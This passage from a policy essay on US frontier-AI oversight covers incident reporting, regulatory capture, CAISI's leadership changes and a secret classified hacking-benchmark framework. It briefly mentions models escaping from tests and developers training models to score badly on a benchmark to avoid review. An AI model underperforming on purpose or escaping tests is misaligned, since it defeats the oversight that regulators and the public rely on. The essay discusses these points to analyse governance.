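which means that the fine must be more than $60 million. California's maximum of $1 million is far too small to matter here. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be about $600 million.

A government can also change the other numbers. If a law protected companies that report promptly and so halved the cost of reporting to $10 million, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough. Doubling the chance of discovery to one in two would have the same effect. SB 53 takes a step towards raising that chance by protecting employees who work on safety risks if they warn the authorities about a serious danger. These figures are invented and leave out companies' concern for their reputations, but they show why a government can be strict and lenient at the same time.

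The Institute for Law & AI suggests a "safe harbour" that shields companies from penalties when they report, as in aviation. Like the aviation version, it should exclude reckless conduct. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the EU code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

Compulsion works best for facts that are easy to define and check, such as whether a model escaped from a test or whether a large training run has started. Voluntary exchange is better for explanations, such as why the model escaped and what researchers expect from the next model, because legislators cannot list those questions in advance. Companies can still keep quiet, but SB 53 gives officials more reason to believe what they volunteer, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk.

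### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

By late 2026, Congress had not passed a law displacing the state rules. California was still implementing SB 53 when Singer and colleagues published their report on 10 November. In October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, described the laws of all three states and called compulsory transparency the right starting point.

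The federal government has nevertheless tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court (Executive Order 14365). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. In August 2026, KPMG still considered the outcome unclear.

Some proposals would replace the state laws with a federal version. In June a frontier developer, apparently OpenAI, suggested writing the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and barring states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override the three states' rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and set federal duties. One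 version did not make the override depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, the override could survive and neither level of government would receive the reports.

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If one of CAISI's testing agreements forbade a company to disclose something that SB 53 requires, the agreement would probably prevail. CAISI has not published the agreements in full, so Californians cannot check whether any of them contains such a term.

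## Regulatory capture: what it is and how to recognise it

If one of CAISI's agreements did excuse a company from reporting an incident to California, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the term was meant to protect a classified test or simply to favour the company. Critics of partnerships worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers public decisions away from the public interest and toward its own. CAISI and NIST do not regulate AI companies, but they decide what to test, what to publish and which standards to recommend, and companies have reasons to influence all of these decisions.

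### Stigler's theory

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. An industry may want subsidies, fixed prices, rules that hold back substitute products, or limits on new competitors. Limits on new competitors are often worth more than cash subsidies, which attract newcomers who then share them.

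Stigler's main example was trucking. By the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. States across the country also tended to allow heavier trucks where rail journeys were longer and trucks therefore threatened the railways less.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out another possible explanation for the national pattern. Thinly populated states have long rail journeys, and heavy trucks also endanger fewer people there, so officials who cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

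Stigler's theory, applied to AI, predicts that the leading companies will ask for licences and expensive tests that start-ups cannot afford. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues, however, that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It adds that other groups, such as lawyers and media companies, could capture an AI regulator to protect themselves from the technology.

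### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. They would expect anyone who makes the charge to show three things:

1. What the public interest requires in the case, stated clearly enough that others could prove it wrong.
2. That policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's.
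3. That the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and plausibly caused a good part of it.

An industry can benefit from regulation without having captured the regulator. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new railway regulator. Olney expected the agency to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while gradually adopting the railways' view. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only what one interested observer predicted.

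Few cases pass the test. The closest American case Carpenter and Moss find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not let any new major airline start since 1938. Even there, they think the industry's role is hard to prove. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* objects that the definition is exceptionally demanding, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases, but think false alarms are currently the bigger problem.

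Requiring proof of capture is reasonable before accusing an agency, but it is too high a standard for taking precautions. An agency that waited for proof before limiting gifts or disclosing its meetings would act too late.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes a policy less useful, but the public is still better off with the policy than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the policy were abolished or completely replaced. If CAISI's reports were slightly too favourable to companies but still led them to fix dangerous flaws, that would be weak capture at most, and the sensible response would be to improve the reports.

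### Lobbying, agreement and capture

Suppose CAISI plans to add laboratory mistakes to its biology tests, so that it can detect the ability that the standard test of factual knowledge misses. A company objects. Three things might happen next:

- **Ordinary lobbying.** The company complains that the new test will delay its launch by three weeks. CAISI listens and keeps the test.
- **Honest agreement.** The company shows that the answer key is full of errors. CAISI checks, finds that the company is right and withdraws the test.
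- **Capture.** The test works well, but the company hints that it may stop supplying models before release. CAISI drops the test, and does the same the next time a company complains.

The second and third cases would look much the same to an outsider, because in both a company complained and a test disappeared. To tell them apart, one would need to know what evidence the company gave and whether CAISI's staff checked it. In a fourth case, both sides could sincerely but mistakenly believe the answer key is wrong, and the public would lose a good test.

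### Jobs and money

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Companies can use these advantages in several ways, most familiarly through jobs and money. An official who hopes to work for a company may avoid annoying it, as may a politician who wants its donations.

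*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. After joining the French AI company Mistral as a co-founder, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. A former minister brings a company knowledge of how government works and contacts among former colleagues.

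Money can also influence policy indirectly, in ways that are harder to judge. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Benjamin Buchanan worked on AI policy in the Biden White House while on leave from Georgetown University. Georgetown paid his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. His research centre there had received $97 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them.

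In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained that large AI companies were using placements like this to influence policy from the inside. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

These connections fall well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard. A critic would have to show that the chip limits harmed the public and that Anthropic or its investor acted to bring them about. Donors often support people who already agree with them, so Buchanan might have recommended the same policy without the grants. But the grants may have made it more likely that someone with his views was available when the White House needed an expert.

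### Too much information, or too little

Companies can also influence officials through the information they supply. US agencies that write rules must consider every comment they receive. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how a well-funded company can gain influence without convincing its opponents, by sending comments, memos and petitions until the staff cannot keep up and smaller groups can no longer afford to take part.

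Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and nobody is trying to manipulate them. An accidental flood of paper would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the industry did not intend the result. But the public would be no better off, so an agency should try to prevent both accidental and deliberate floods.

Public comments on AI show little sign of such a flood. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence overall, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study covers only written comments, and companies may prefer to raise important points in private meetings.

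The NIST AI Consortium could be easier to overwhelm. A company could send ten engineers to a task group where a charity has one part-time volunteer. The volunteer could not check ten people's technical objections, even if every objection were sincere.

With frontier models, officials more often have too little information. A company can answer slowly, leave out awkward facts, or talk mainly about its most responsible projects. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited GPT-4, about which OpenAI published less than about its earlier models. Companies may have good commercial reasons for this, but officials who know only what a company chose to tell them will tend to see the problem as the company does.

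### Shared outlook and status

Officials can also come to agree with an industry without being paid or lacking information. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), James Kwak argued that banks had won over their regulators before the 2008 crash partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. According to a summary in ProMarket, he thought that regulators more readily adopt the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, who have higher status, or whom they know socially.

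Status seems to matter most in AI. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives who dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that only the people who build AI understand it. None of the interviewees thought that officials had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak believed they had with banking.

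Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that this kind of influence is hard to prove, because every regulatory decision has many causes. Officials and engineers may also share a belief because it is true. An agency can at least check whether its staff have heard the best case against the industry's view from someone they respect.

### Access that a company can withdraw

An agency that needs a company's permission to see its models has a reason to keep the company happy, even if nobody at the agency wants a job there. Suppose publishing a critical finding would be worth 10 points to the public, but there is a one-in-four chance that the company would respond by ending the agency's access, which is worth 60 points to the public over the next few years. The expected loss from publishing is 15 points, more than the 10 points gained, so an official who cares only about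 the public would keep quiet.

The official would face the same choice with each later finding. Companies would eventually notice that the agency never publishes anything critical, and would have less reason to fix the problems it finds. Access would then be worth less than 60 points, even though the agency had given up its independence to protect it.

If a second source could give the agency half of the same information, the expected loss would be only 7.5 points and the official would publish. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a company may never have to make a threat. Without a threat, it would be hard to prove the intent that Carpenter and Moss require.

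The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that a similar concern had affected their report. A company's need for the government's goodwill protects a testing agency only if the rest of the government would back the agency in a dispute.

### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues carried out the main interview study of industry influence on US AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Ten were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, five with academics and other researchers, and two with current or former congressional staff. The interviewer showed each interviewee a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

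| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials in private or at events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers or lend them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts or choose which to release |
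| Status | 7 | Officials defer to prestigious executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for content or host events with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies or investors give politicians money or other benefits |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send more than officials can read |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They mainly feared that industry would get weak rules or none at all, whereas Stigler emphasised barriers to competition. Only three interviews touched on companies using rules against competitors. One expert thought such barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

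The counts show what these experts considered important, not how often companies use each channel or whether it works. The list may also have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the study lacks the industry's view. The interviews took place before CAISI signed its first testing agreements, so the experts could not say how those had worked.

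Agenda-setting is the form of capture that matters most for partnerships, because companies and officials decide together what to measure. Some of the experts worried that companies' voluntary safety policies would become the starting point for regulation. California's SB 53 is consistent with that concern because it relies on developers' own safety frameworks, but legislators could also have chosen this approach because nobody outside the companies knew enough to write detailed rules.

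*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defines 27 mechanisms of capture and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. It concludes that policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency.

The study's data cannot show how much capture there is, as the researchers acknowledge. Its mechanisms include lobbying, private meetings and breaking copyright law, none of which amounts to capture by itself. The choice of articles also affected the results a great deal. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Before discussing their differences, the two people who labelled each article had no mechanism in common for 35 of the 100. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics to look out for.

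### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation is a harder case, with a long public record. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf that new aircraft meet its rules. Boeing pays these employees and the FAA supervises them. Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with new software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

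The first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is easy here, since the public interest clearly required an aircraft that could cope with one broken sensor. There is also good evidence that oversight fell short. The US House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's supervision was grossly insufficient. It described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did this work for the FAA reported possible undue pressure.

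The third part is harder. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and so the software did not appear in pilots' manuals. A jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud. The deception was deliberate, but deceiving officials is different from capturing them. If the FAA had known the truth, it might well have insisted on more training. The FAA managers who sided with Boeing against their own experts are better evidence of capture.

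The delegation had several causes. The FAA had relied for decades on private individuals to help certify aircraft, and Congress had encouraged it to delegate more. Congress passed another law encouraging delegation in October 2018, with the industry's support, but that law cannot have contributed to the decision because the FAA had already certified the MAX in March 2017.

The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department defended the delegation system as effective but recommended improvements. Boeing said it had learned hard lessons and made fundamental changes.

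The evidence fits weak capture combined with deception. Congress seems to have taken a similar view, because in late 2020 it kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over which company employees do the work.

Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. An AI company can just as easily change a model after a government test, and UK AISI's results for two versions of Claude Mythos Preview show how much such a change can matter.

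### Who sits in the consortium

Critics of a partnership often begin by counting its members. The founding list that NIST published for its consortium in February 2024 has 224 different entries. Here they are by type, judging mainly by name:

| Type | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | 52% |
| Trade and industry bodies | 14 | 6% |
| Universities and their research centres | 38 | 17% |
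| Charities, research institutes and other non-profits | 52 | 23% |
| Government bodies | 3 | 1% |

Some members are hard to classify. For example, the Linux Foundation's AI group and MLCommons are non-profits, but they count here as industry bodies because companies do much of their work. Companies and their associations make up 58% of the list, and reclassifying a few such members would not change that share much.

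The companies in that majority do not all have the same interests. Bank of America, Pfizer and the tractor maker Deere buy AI systems and would benefit from tests that expose bad ones. Deloitte, KPMG and several smaller firms sell advice or audits, so stricter standards could bring them more work. Only six entries are companies that now belong to the Frontier Model Forum, although the Forum itself is also a member.

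NIST can also answer that companies cannot outvote it because it has final authority over the consortium's work. But a few companies could still dominate if they sent the most people and wrote the first drafts. The membership list shows only who could have influenced the consortium, so checking whether this happened would require attendance records and successive versions of each document, with the name of whoever asked for each change.

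### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, became director of CAISI. The White House removed him after four days, according to Transformer. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, cites a *Washington Post* report that officials removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

There was a reasonable case for caution, because a director fresh from one company might favour former colleagues, or at least make the company's rivals less willing to share secrets. Government ethics rules normally keep new officials out of particular matters involving a recent employer for a year. That would have been awkward for Burns, because CAISI then had testing agreements with only two frontier developers, and Anthropic was one of them.

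However, preventing capture may not have been the main reason for the removal. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military use of its models, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to hostility toward the company. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety months later, so having worked for an AI company did not disqualify everyone. The case therefore also shows the White House directing CAISI, which carries its own risks.

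A week after the *Post*'s report, NIST confirmed that Chris Fall would lead CAISI. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent almost four years as a vice president at MITRE, the non-profit that handles airlines' safety data. He had far more experience than Burns of running public research, but CAISI lost a director with recent inside knowledge of a frontier company. That knowledge would help a director judge which questions to ask and which answers to doubt.

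The removal may also discourage other researchers from leaving AI companies for the government. Those who do usually accept lower pay, and now have reason to fear losing the new job within a week. If only people without industry experience apply, CAISI will depend more on companies to explain their own technology, so a removal meant to limit industry influence could increase it in another form.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

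**Public-interest groups.** In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a tripartite model, in which a public-interest group joins the regulator and the company. The group would see all the regulator's information, take part in negotiations, and have the same power as the regulator to sue the company. The company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group, and the group could expose a deal that was too generous. NIST's consortium gives charities a seat, but not that access to information or the power to sue.

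In AI, a group with full access would see CAISI's test results for unreleased models. Companies might then share less, and some of the results are classified. The power to sue would be of little use unless Congress gave developers duties that courts could enforce. Public-interest groups also have their own aims and funders, and companies could capture them too. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted groups to compete for the role, so that a better one could replace any that grew too close to industry. Few organisations have the staff to test frontier models, so competition might be weak.

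**Independent funding.** Wei and colleagues recommend public money for government expertise, academic research and auditors, so that fewer of them depend on companies. A draft bill in Congress would authorise $100 million for CAISI, Transformer reports, while a spending ceiling limits a narrower bill to $20 million. More money would let CAISI hire more staff and run longer tests, but would not give it the right to see a model. Private foundations can also help, though they may have ties to the industry. Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, but a sceptic might still worry about grants from a charity with such a stake.

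**Cooling-off periods.** Federal law already bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave. A longer ban, or one that covered any job at an AI company, would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. It would also deter recruits, who would have few other employers to go to and whose technical knowledge would soon go out of date while they waited. Bans on particular tasks have fewer of these drawbacks. For example, a former OpenAI employee could test Google's models but not OpenAI's, and would have to sell any OpenAI shares. Such rules need ethics officers who understand the industry, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that ethics officers often do not.

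**Limits on information.** Wagner suggests that courts should defer less to an agency when only one side has participated fully in making a rule. She also proposes appointing advocates for people who cannot afford to participate, and setting large companies against one another so that they expose weaknesses in each other's arguments. The last idea would suit AI, where rivals can judge one another's technical claims better than officials can. It would fail on any question where the whole industry wants the same answer.

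A public list of meetings would show who had an official's attention. It could also reveal whether companies say the same things in private as in public. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private, and *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025) reports the same impression. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. One had attended dinners that pushed the limits on gifts as far as possible, and lobbyists could move more of their conversations to settings that no rule covers.

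A list of meetings also does not show whether anyone changed their mind. An agency could instead write down its provisional view before it consults companies, then record each later change, who asked for it and what evidence they gave. It could keep sensitive parts secret for a time but let an inspector general read them immediately. In the biology example, the record would show whether CAISI dropped its test because of errors in the answer key or because of a hint about access, unless staff left the hint out, so the inspector would also have to interview them.

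## Secrecy and political control

A record of who asked CAISI to change a test would have to include requests from politicians as well as companies. An expert agency can lose its independence to its political leaders, who may want a favoured company to look safe or a disfavoured one to look dangerous.

A government can also learn a great deal and share little of it. Suppose officials test an unreleased model and find that it can break into hospital networks. If only a dozen officials see the result, they know nearly as much as the company does, but Congress cannot judge whether the law is strict enough, outside scientists cannot check the test, and hospitals do not know that they should prepare.

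### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Much of it concerns defending government networks and critical infrastructure against hackers. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a benchmark and a framework for using it.

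The benchmark is classified and measures how good a model is at hacking. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting CISA, the Department of War, and the president's cyber and science advisers. NIST's director is only consulted, and the order does not mention CAISI, which had held testing agreements with frontier developers since 2024.

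The framework is voluntary and has three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

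The order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public might wait longer. Thirty days is also a maximum, and a developer could offer three. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The order rules out compulsory licences for new models, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the reviews and the trusted-partner tier could become something companies feel they have to accept. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that the government could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the definition is narrow, or the review is too short.

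A developer that asks officials about a model under development reveals that the model exists, which helps them follow research. The Congressional Research Service also expects that participants may face more probing questions about a model's design and training data. The answers could reveal unpublished training methods, which officials can rarely work out by testing the model.

But the benchmark measures only hacking ability. The model that had learned to correct mistakes in laboratory work would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking, regardless of its knowledge of biological viruses.

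### The reports that stopped

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

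The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, and the White House neither confirmed nor denied the story in its reply. Those sources said some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. The pause may therefore have had as much to do with which agency was in charge as with dangerous information.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June. In his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Budd (2026) welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Only Budd signed the letter, but his office first announced it as the work of a bipartisan group of senators, according to an archived copy of *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research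 on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

Both evaluations Budd cited were of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The case for secrecy is weaker for such models because anyone can download them. CAISI does not need the company's permission to test them, so it has no confidential access to protect.

The pause was also incomplete. In July, NIST published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in which CAISI and UK AISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited this assessment in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Khanna complained that CAISI had nevertheless stopped publishing results on whether Chinese models repeat their government's propaganda, though the AI Action Plan required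 it to study this and publish as appropriate.

No obvious rule explains these decisions. If the administration had feared helping attackers, it would have had more reason to withhold the hacking results than the propaganda results, and it would have published both if it had wanted to make Chinese models look bad. Officials may have decided case by case, or UK AISI may have wanted the joint assessment published.

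### Rules that only participants can read

The White House finished the framework on time. An official announced on 3 August that the tests were final but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it and would give details only to participating companies.

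Those companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September 2026, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

The order and the decision not to publish the framework leave different groups knowing very different amounts:

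| Group | Rules of the framework | Results of the classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies in charge | Yes | Yes |
| Participating developers | Yes | When officials think it appropriate |
| Outside researchers | No | When officials think it appropriate |
| Congress | Only if the administration shares them | No duty to report them |
| The public | No | No |

Companies outside the process have a commercial complaint. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), critics say the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. Small developers cannot prepare for a review if they do not know what would trigger one. They may not need to, because Politico has reported that the tests cover only the top products of US developers, but they cannot check this.

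Trusted partners may gain even more, because a bank that gets a powerful model a month early can find and fix flaws in its software before criminals have the same tool. Officials who help choose the partners are therefore doing some companies a valuable favour, and a company that hopes to be on the next list has a reason not to criticise those officials. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners.

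Secrecy also makes regulatory capture harder to detect. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would have to show that a policy moved toward the industry's interests and that the industry pushed it there. If Google persuaded officials to shorten the review from 30 days to ten, nobody outside the process would see either version.

### What needs to be secret

Officials have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Developers who knew the benchmark's questions could train their models to do well on them, or to do badly to avoid a review. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system would help criminals repeat the attack. Companies will also show more to officials they trust to protect trade secrets, and the order provides for nondisclosure rules.

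A Semafor columnist thinks the framework's real use is to give the government advance notice of AI developments, which could have strategic military value in both attack and defence. The government would want to keep that kind of advantage private anyway.

These arguments support hiding the test questions, working attacks and training methods, but they are much less persuasive for hiding the rules. A hacker gains nothing from learning how many days a review lasts, what makes a hospital a trusted partner, or how a developer can appeal. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, so the administration could publish most of the framework without changing the order.

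Other safety agencies disclose much more. The Semafor columnist points out that the government does not use secret methods to approve medicines or secret tests for car safety. The Associated Press report in ABC News makes a similar comparison with federal crash tests, whose data researchers analyse and share with the public. The comparison with cars is imperfect because a crash-test report does not help anyone cause a crash. But UK AISI has published success rates for named models on simulated cyberattacks, so a government can describe how dangerous a model is without explaining how to misuse it.

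Publication also helps people find mistakes. Readers know that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start in UK AISI's Zero Energy test, and they can discount the result. If the NSA's benchmark had a similar error, only people with security clearances could notice it, and many of them would work for the agencies that wrote the benchmark.

The columnist also doubts that the government has much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. If he is right, secrecy mainly conceals how uncertain the tests are. Members of Congress need to know about that uncertainty to decide whether voluntary testing is enough.

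### Closer to the White House

CAISI has lost some of its independence from the White House. Chris Fall, who became director after the White House removed Collin Burns, left in July after about three months. Khanna's letter describes his departure as a resignation in one place and as an ousting by the White House in another. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run the centre as acting director.

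In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the story. Six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce Department official, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI. That was around April, before the order and the pause in publication.

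On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than a formal transfer. If CAISI formally belonged to the White House, Congress would know whom to question about a change to a test. But its staff work for the Commerce Department, so Lutnick could attribute a decision to the White House, and the White House could respond that CAISI is not its agency.

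Supporters of closer ties told the Associated Press that such ties could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The gain in prominence is plausible, because CAISI's staff might have had more influence on the June decisions about Anthropic's models if they had worked alongside the people who made those decisions.

Clearer leadership would also help. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described Lutnick imposing export controls while Fall and Cairncross each held technical meetings in Washington. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while allies of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. A company with an awkward finding could reasonably have been unsure which official to report it to.

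Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Findings could just as easily become harsher when a company is out of favour. Either could happen without an order, because staff may word findings to suit what they know their superiors want to hear. No case is publicly known, but outsiders would be unlikely to spot one while most of CAISI's reports remain unpublished.

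Influence that depends on personal ties can also disappear quickly. For eight months, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, coordinated the agencies that deal with AI. She has since left that job, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the administration's efforts to replace what it lost. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who shaped much of Trump's AI policy, had already stepped back or made plans to leave by the summer. If CAISI had relied on any of these people for protection, it would now have to find it elsewhere.

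### Independent assessors and published criteria

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes two changes to the order. She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. The order is slightly better than she describes, because the Treasury and CISA share the design of the benchmark. But the director still has the final say on the results of a test his own agency helped write.

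The NSA may also want to use the models it assesses. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. An agency that hopes to use a model for its own hacking has a reason to want early access, regardless of the risk the model poses to the public.

Liu first proposes using federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. The government pays for these research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre at MITRE, but does not run them. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud computing services for government use.

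This would protect well against technical mistakes and industry influence, but less well against political pressure. The centres depend on contracts with the departments whose work they would be checking, and Liu wants the Pentagon to choose them. An assessor that found the NSA's threshold much too high would be telling an important customer that it was wrong. Its report would probably also be classified, so the public would not learn about the disagreement. The proposal would be stronger if the assessors also had to send their conclusions to the congressional committees with access to classified information.

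Review by another organisation also takes time. Liu considers the delay manageable, but even a week would be a large part of a 30-day window. Assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark once in advance and then closely reviewing only models near the threshold.

Her second proposal is for NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. A regional power company could then see whether it qualified and what it would have to improve. This would cost little and reveal nothing about the benchmark. To let outsiders check whether officials followed the criteria, the government would also have to publish the list of partners, or at least give rejected applicants its reasons.

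Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Benjamin Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, want Congress to go further and require outside audits of developers' safety claims. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* notes that Buchanan also advises Anthropic as an outsider. Their agreement suggests that the idea has some support in both parties, though Buchanan's role at Anthropic gives critics a reason to ask who would benefit.

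### Bills to put CAISI on a legal footing

Congress has not established CAISI in law, which makes it easier for an administration to rename it, give its work to someone else or close it. Several bills would change this.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, has advanced furthest. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June and sent it to the full House. The committee's text would require the commerce secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST within 60 days of enactment (House Science Committee, 2026). This would be the centre's fourth name, and it would restore the abbreviation CAISI.

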